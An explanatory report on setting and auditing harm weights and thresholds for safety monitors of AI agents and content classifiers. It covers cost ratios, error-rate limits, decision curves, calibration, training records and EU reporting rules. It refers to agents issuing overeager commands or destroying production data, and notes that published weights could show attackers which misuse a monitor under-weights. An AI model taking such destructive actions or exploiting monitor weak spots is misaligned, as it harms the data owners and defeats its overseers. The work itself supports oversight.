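Nobody has data on how much harm an AI-assisted pandemic would do, so any weight for it is a guess, and that guess can determine whether disasters or ordinary harms make up most of the expected harm. Suppose the ordinary harms in a million requests add up to 1,000 units, and each request has a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a disaster. If the disaster would do 100,000 units of harm, it adds 100 expected units, or 9% of the total. If it would do 10 million units, it adds 10,000, or 91%. Reasonable people could hold either estimate, and years of ordinary operation would probably not show which was right.

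Consulting experts narrows the range of estimates less than it seems to. Saeri and colleagues first defined a catastrophic financial loss as $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after six people tested the survey and found the figure too low compared with the other levels. The researchers describe the resulting probabilities as summaries of belief, not as real-world frequencies. A developer can at least calculate decisions with both the low and the high guess, and the exact number doesn't matter where those decisions agree.

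### Who pays and who decides

A single ratio also doesn't show whose losses it compares. A security researcher loses an afternoon when a monitor wrongly blocks them, and a hospital may lose its records when the monitor misses an attacker. The company that sets the threshold bears only part of either loss. Suppose outsiders lose 1,000 units from a miss and the company loses 10, through liability and damage to its reputation, while a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit each for the user and the company. The company should then flag anything above a 9% chance of harm if it counts only its own losses, but anything above 0.2% if it counts everyone's.

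Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw the same mismatch across AI risks in general. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for prevention. This is a reason not to let developers choose weights alone, but it doesn't settle who should choose instead. Jiang and colleagues favour adapting moderation to each country, but recognise that people within a country also disagree. People who have experienced a harm and people often affected by false alarms both have a strong claim to a say in the weights.

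Somebody must then combine the answers into one weight. The ratios from Ali and colleagues' ten participants have a median of about 6.5 and a mean of about 10.6. The mean is higher because two people considered a miss 31 times as bad as a false alarm. The median leads to a threshold of 13% and the mean to one of 9%. Using the mean gives those two people much more influence, which may or may not be fair.

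### A limit in place of a weight

Operators who can't agree on a ratio can set a limit on one type of error. Neyman–Pearson classification fixes the highest acceptable rate for that error, then makes the other as rare as possible. For example, a monitor might have to catch at least 99% of attempts to destroy production data while raising as few false alarms as possible. For its weapons classifiers, Anthropic instead limited the share of ordinary conversations they could refuse.

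Huang notes that clinicians already work this way, for example by comparing cancer tests at a fixed sensitivity. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that limits are easier to choose and interpret than costs, especially with several classes. It sets separate limits on how often a classifier may put patients into a less severe category than their true one. A regulator or customer can also understand a limit such as "we miss at most one in a hundred."

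If a threshold only just meets a limit on the miss rate in test data, the true miss rate will often be above the limit by chance. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) identifies this problem in common practice. One remedy is to set the threshold from the lowest scores among harmful examples that the model hasn't seen. To be 95% sure of missing no more than 5% of harmful cases, an operator needs at least 59 such examples and must flag everything that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. A 1% limit needs 299 examples, and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995. Anthropic's test of auto mode had only 52 real overeager commands, too few to guarantee even the 5% limit with that confidence.

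Reusing the training data makes the problem worse. In simulations, Huang fitted classifiers to catch 95% of cases and found that they caught fewer on average in new data, because the fitting had partly matched chance patterns in the sample. Cutting this shortfall to a quarter takes about eight times as much data. Huang's correction estimates the shortfall by repeatedly splitting the data in half, then adjusts the threshold.

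Setting a limit on an error rate still implies a ratio between the weights on misses and false alarms, because every threshold implies one. If catching 99% of attempts requires flagging everything above a 0.1% chance of harm, the operator accepts up to 999 false alarms to prevent one miss. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to find classifiers that satisfy several error limits by solving an equivalent cost-sensitive problem.

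The implied ratio also changes with how common harmful actions are, even if nobody chooses to change it. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and lowering the miss rate from 2% to 1% catches one more of them but adds 5,000 false alarms. If only ten in a million were harmful, the same limit would add about 50,000 false alarms per additional harmful action caught. A fixed weight would raise the threshold on the original score in this case, but a fixed limit leaves it unchanged. Limits also treat every miss within a category alike, so an operator who uses one for production databases still needs weights or narrower categories to distinguish the loss of a table from a loss that destroys the company.

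## How harm weights can be audited

An auditor can calculate an operator's harm weight from the threshold they use, even if the operator never chose a weight. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains that every probability threshold corresponds to exactly one ratio between the loss from a miss and the loss from a false alarm. For example, flagging everything above 10% treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The auditor can then ask whether the operator agrees with that ratio.

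### The ratio behind a threshold

An auditor who has only error rates can calculate the ratio from how recall and the false-positive rate change together. Suppose that lowering the threshold slightly raises recall by Δr and the false-positive rate by Δf. If π is the base rate, the change catches an extra πΔr harmful items per item judged and adds (1 − π)Δf false alarms. It is worthwhile as long as πΔr · c_FN is larger than (1 − π)Δf · c_FP. At the best threshold the two are equal, so

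Δr/Δf = ((1 − π)/π) · (c_FP/c_FN).

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots recall against false-positive rate. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives an example with five harmless items for every harmful one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the slope at the best threshold is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad, the slope is 1/5, so the operator should accept up to five more points of false-positive rate for one more point of recall.

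Harmful items are much rarer for most monitors. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a slope of 50, the operator is treating a miss as 9,999/50, or about 200, times as bad as a false alarm. In a million actions, raising the false-positive rate by 0.01 percentage points would add about 100 false alarms. It would also raise recall by half a percentage point and so catch 0.5 more harmful actions on average. An operator who considers a miss 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm should keep lowering the threshold until the slope is about 5.6.

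Reading the ratio directly from the threshold can give a very different answer if the scores aren't calibrated for live traffic. Suppose a classifier is trained and calibrated on data in which half the examples are harmful. Its threshold at the point where the slope is 50 would be about 0.98. Taken at face value, that threshold means that a false alarm is about 50 times as bad as a miss, but in live traffic it means that a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

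The implied ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of the base rate. The slope can be uncertain too. With 100 harmful examples in the test set, each one the monitor catches raises recall by one percentage point, so the estimate of the slope between two nearby thresholds is very rough.

If the operator tested only a few thresholds, the auditor can infer only a range of ratios. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) gives an example in which the slopes on either side of the chosen point are 1.5 and 2.4. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that point would be the best available for any ratio between about 4,200 and 6,700.

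### Net benefit

Doctors have a similar problem when they decide whether a test is worth using. Vickers and Elkin proposed a method called decision curve analysis in 2006, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain. The method gives each policy a net benefit:

net benefit = recall × π − false-positive rate × (1 − π) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

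where *t* is the probability above which a doctor would act. The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as correct detections. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one detection.

In their example, 10% of men with a raised result on a blood test have high-grade prostate cancer. A second test catches 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. The table applies the formula to the second test and to two simple policies, with net benefit measured in cancers found per 100 men.

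| Policy | Threshold 5% (a miss is 19 times as bad) | Threshold 10% (9 times) | Threshold 20% (4 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biopsy men who test positive** | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| **Biopsy everyone** | 5.3 | 0 | −12.5 |
| **Biopsy nobody** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, using the test is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies. A decision curve plots these figures for every reasonable threshold. The test is better than biopsying everyone or no one if a missed cancer is between 2.25 and 13.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For a patient who considers a missed cancer more than 13.5 times as bad, having the biopsy without the test is the better choice.

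### When one monitor overtakes another

The same arithmetic shows which harm weights favour which monitor. Suppose monitor A has 80% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate, and monitor B has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a million actions, 100 of them harmful, B catches ten more harmful actions than A but raises about 8,000 more false alarms. B is therefore better only if a miss is more than 800 times as bad as a false alarm.

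| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Best policy |
|---|---|
| **Less than 25 times** | Allow everything |
| **25 to 800 times** | Monitor A |
| **800 to 99,000 times** | Monitor B |
| **More than 99,000 times** | Block everything |

An operator who can only place the ratio between 50 and 500 can still choose A. If the plausible range is 300 to 3,000, the choice depends on where in that range the ratio falls, so the operator needs a better estimate.

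Drummond and Holte's cost curves show such comparisons on a graph. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the harm weights into one number:

*x* = π · c_FN / (π · c_FN + (1 − π) · c_FP).

The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of the cost of getting everything wrong. A monitor with a fixed threshold is a straight line from its false-positive rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The lines for A and B cross at *x* = 0.074, which corresponds to a ratio of 800 if 100 in a million actions are harmful, and 8,000 if only ten are. An operator can therefore also see what happens if the base rate is wrong.

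Drummond and Holte compared a decision tree with a one-question rule on Japanese credit applications. The two models' lines cross at *x* = 0.445, which is also the share of applications in the dataset that were positive, so on those data the models have the same error rate when all errors count equally. The one-question rule is better whenever missing a positive is the worse error, and the tree is better whenever a false positive is worse.

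They also approximately reproduced earlier experiments that compared ways of resampling the training data when one error was up to ten times as bad as the other. On one dataset of sonar readings, when the ratio was five or ten to one, every resampled classifier had a higher expected loss than putting every case in the same class. An audit should therefore always include "allow everything" and "block everything" in the comparison, especially when it tests extreme weights.

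### What most evaluations leave out

Machine learning papers rarely report results in a form that allows these comparisons. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Fewer than 15% reported a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

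F1 can be as misleading as accuracy. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) studied predictions of which telephone customers would leave. Losing a customer cost 24 times their monthly bill, and an offer to keep one cost $50. If the offer always works, it is worth making to a customer who pays $50 a month when their chance of leaving is above 4.2%. In the tests, the lowest-cost threshold was between 4% and 7%, while the threshold with the best F1 was roughly five to ten times as high. Using the lower threshold saved about $78,000 per 1,000 customers. An offer that worked only half the time would double the break-even threshold and reduce the saving.

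Proper scoring rules have the opposite problem, because they average over every ratio, including ones that no operator would consider. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. If that range is 1% to 5%, scores of 30% and 90% both count as 5%, since any operator with a threshold in that range would flag both items. Like the ordinary Brier score, this measure makes sense only if people treat the scores as probabilities when acting on them.

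They tested this on predictions of breast cancer, where guidelines recommend a preventive drug above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of their four models used a 2% threshold during training. It had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. But across thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it had the lowest average loss, about 18% below the rest. This is some evidence for building consequences into training, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain could have come from recalibrating an ordinary model.

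For services with limited capacity, Chan and colleagues propose a similar measure called Operational AUC, which covers only the thresholds those services would use.

### Testing a weighted monitor

An auditor can test whether weighted training helped by comparing a weighted and an unweighted monitor at the same false-positive rate, with both trained on the same data. The robot study lacks this comparison. The auditor should choose the thresholds on one set of harmless actions and check them on another. With 10,000 harmless actions, a measured false-positive rate of 0.4% could be off by about 0.12 percentage points in either direction.

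The comparison should also give the unweighted monitor the best available decision rule. If the operator could multiply the monitor's probabilities by an estimate of severity, leaving out that step would bias the comparison towards weighted training.

The auditor should then report recall separately for each level of severity, because minor cases can dominate the average. Severe cases are usually scarce. Suppose there are 20, and the weighted monitor catches 18 while the unweighted one catches 15. The 95% intervals for recall are 68% to 99% and 51% to 91%. Since both monitors judged the same cases, the auditor can compare them using only the cases where they disagreed. If the weighted monitor caught the same 15 plus three more, that is weak evidence that it is better, because three disagreements between equally good monitors would all favor the same one a quarter of the time. Six disagreements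 would all favor the same one only about 3% of the time.

Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance shouldn't decide which model to use. If one bus takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, a person in a hurry should take the faster one even if the difference isn't significant. Similarly, an operator who must choose between two finished monitors today should pick the one that scored better. An auditor who wants to know whether weighting works in general still needs confidence intervals, partly to decide whether to collect additional severe cases.

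Calibration needs its own check, because ranking measures don't detect miscalibration. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten would leave AUROC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. For a monitor, calibration is most important to check for scores near the threshold.

The method of recalibration matters too. Roy found that isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed frequencies while keeping their order, was best for four of five models. Temperature scaling, which divides every item's log-odds by the same number, failed on models trained with class weights. Roy attributes this failure to scores bunching at two extremes. A simpler reason to avoid temperature scaling after weighted training is that a fixed harm weight adds a constant to the log-odds, which division can't remove.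 An item with a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so its score stays at 0.5 even if only 1% of such items are harmful.

Next, the auditor should vary the weights, as Kramár and colleagues did when they published results for Gemini under two weightings. If the weights are used only in a decision rule, the auditor can recalculate the results from the same scores. Weighted training requires a new model for each combination of weighting and random starting point, so testing five weightings with five starting points each means training 25 models.

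Finally, the auditor needs a held-out sample of low-weight harms. Suppose the weighted monitor catches three more severe actions a month, saving 1,800 minutes each, but its recall on petty deletions falls from 80% to 30%. If there are 1,000 attempted petty deletions a month and each miss loses five minutes, the monitor saves 5,400 minutes and loses 2,500. The advantage would disappear if petty attempts rose to about 2,160 a month. Repeating the test regularly with fresh cases would show whether attempts are rising or recall is falling.

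### Weights inside a trained model

If harm weights are in a decision rule, an auditor can read them from a table, change one, and immediately see which decisions would change. Weighted training spreads the weights' effect across the model's parameters, so an auditor can't read the weights from the trained model.

The auditor can measure the overall effect on the scores, but different training choices can produce the same effect. If 1% of the items that score 0.5 turn out harmful, the developer may have used a weight of 99 on data with the live base rate, or used no weight and collected extra harmful examples until the odds of harm in the training data were 99 times those in live traffic. A weight of 1,000 whose effect had partly faded would look the same. The auditor needs the training records to tell these cases apart.

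The table shows what such a record might contain for an invented monitor.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| **Weights and their unit** | Lost production data 1,800, lost test log 5, false alarm 1, in minutes |
| **Where the numbers came from** | Repair times in 14 incidents, customers' losses not included |
| **Where the weights were applied** | Training loss, capped at 100; threshold chosen without weights |
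| **Base rate** | 50% in training, about 0.01% in live traffic |
| **Training that could weaken the weights** | Three epochs, with the L2 setting |
| **Unweighted comparison** | Recall at each severity level, at a false-positive rate of 0.4% |
| **Range over which the choice holds** | Better than the unweighted monitor if a miss is 300 to 20,000 times as bad |

Keeping the unweighted model would also help, because an operator who later disagrees with the weights could apply new ones to that model's scores.

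The developer should also record when it copied or generated extra examples of rare harms. In Roy's tests, generating artificial examples before splitting off the test data inflated F1 by 13.1 points, because about 36% of the artificial training examples were blends that included test cases. Applying class weights before the split caused no such inflation. Weighting the loss is therefore safer in this respect than adding examples, even though the two have similar effects on training.

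### What regulators ask for

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the format. Companies must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and the largest platforms must break down these figures by language. The first reports in this format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

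The template's section on automated moderation has no field for harm weights. A company could disclose its thresholds and weights in the description of the "parameters set" for automated systems, but the template doesn't list either. Every post also counts equally toward precision and recall, so a classifier that removes 900 of 1,000 insults and none of ten credible threats has a recall of 89%.

An outsider can infer little about a platform's implied harm weight from these figures. Precision of 90% means one wrong removal for every nine correct ones, so using the classifier is better than removing nothing as long as a miss is more than a ninth as bad as a wrong removal. To calculate a slope, the outsider would also need the error rates at a second threshold, which the template doesn't include.

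Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the accuracy information published so far essentially meaningless. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter, and successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests more wrongful removals, but many people never appeal, so nobody outside Meta could calculate the precision. The new template partly addresses this complaint by explicitly including precision and recall. However, each company can still choose how to measure them, and the template specifies recall on "automatically removed content", which no company can calculate without also checking posts it left up.

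The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to document harm weights. According to the text published by the European Commission, the technical documentation for AI systems the law classes as high-risk must explain "what the system is designed to optimise for", how much different parameters matter and what trade-offs the developer made. Harm weights in a training loss seem to fit that description, although the law doesn't mention them. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya has similar wording for general-purpose models, but it covers the model itself rather than a separate classifier that checks it.

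Many safety classifiers fall outside the high-risk category, which covers particular uses such as medical devices and hiring. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and let smaller companies submit simplified documentation.

Outside evaluators are gaining access to models under rules that don't focus on harm weights. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how the Commission gets access to general-purpose models and appoints independent experts to evaluate them. If experts could run a provider's safety classifier on their own examples, they could estimate its implied ratio. They would still need the training records to learn which weights the developer intended.

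Publishing those records in full could help attackers, because it would show them which kinds of misuse a monitor gives the least weight. The AI Act's technical documentation is a better place for exact weights than a public transparency report, because it goes to regulators and the bodies that certify products. A public report could still give broad ranges for recall at each level of severity.
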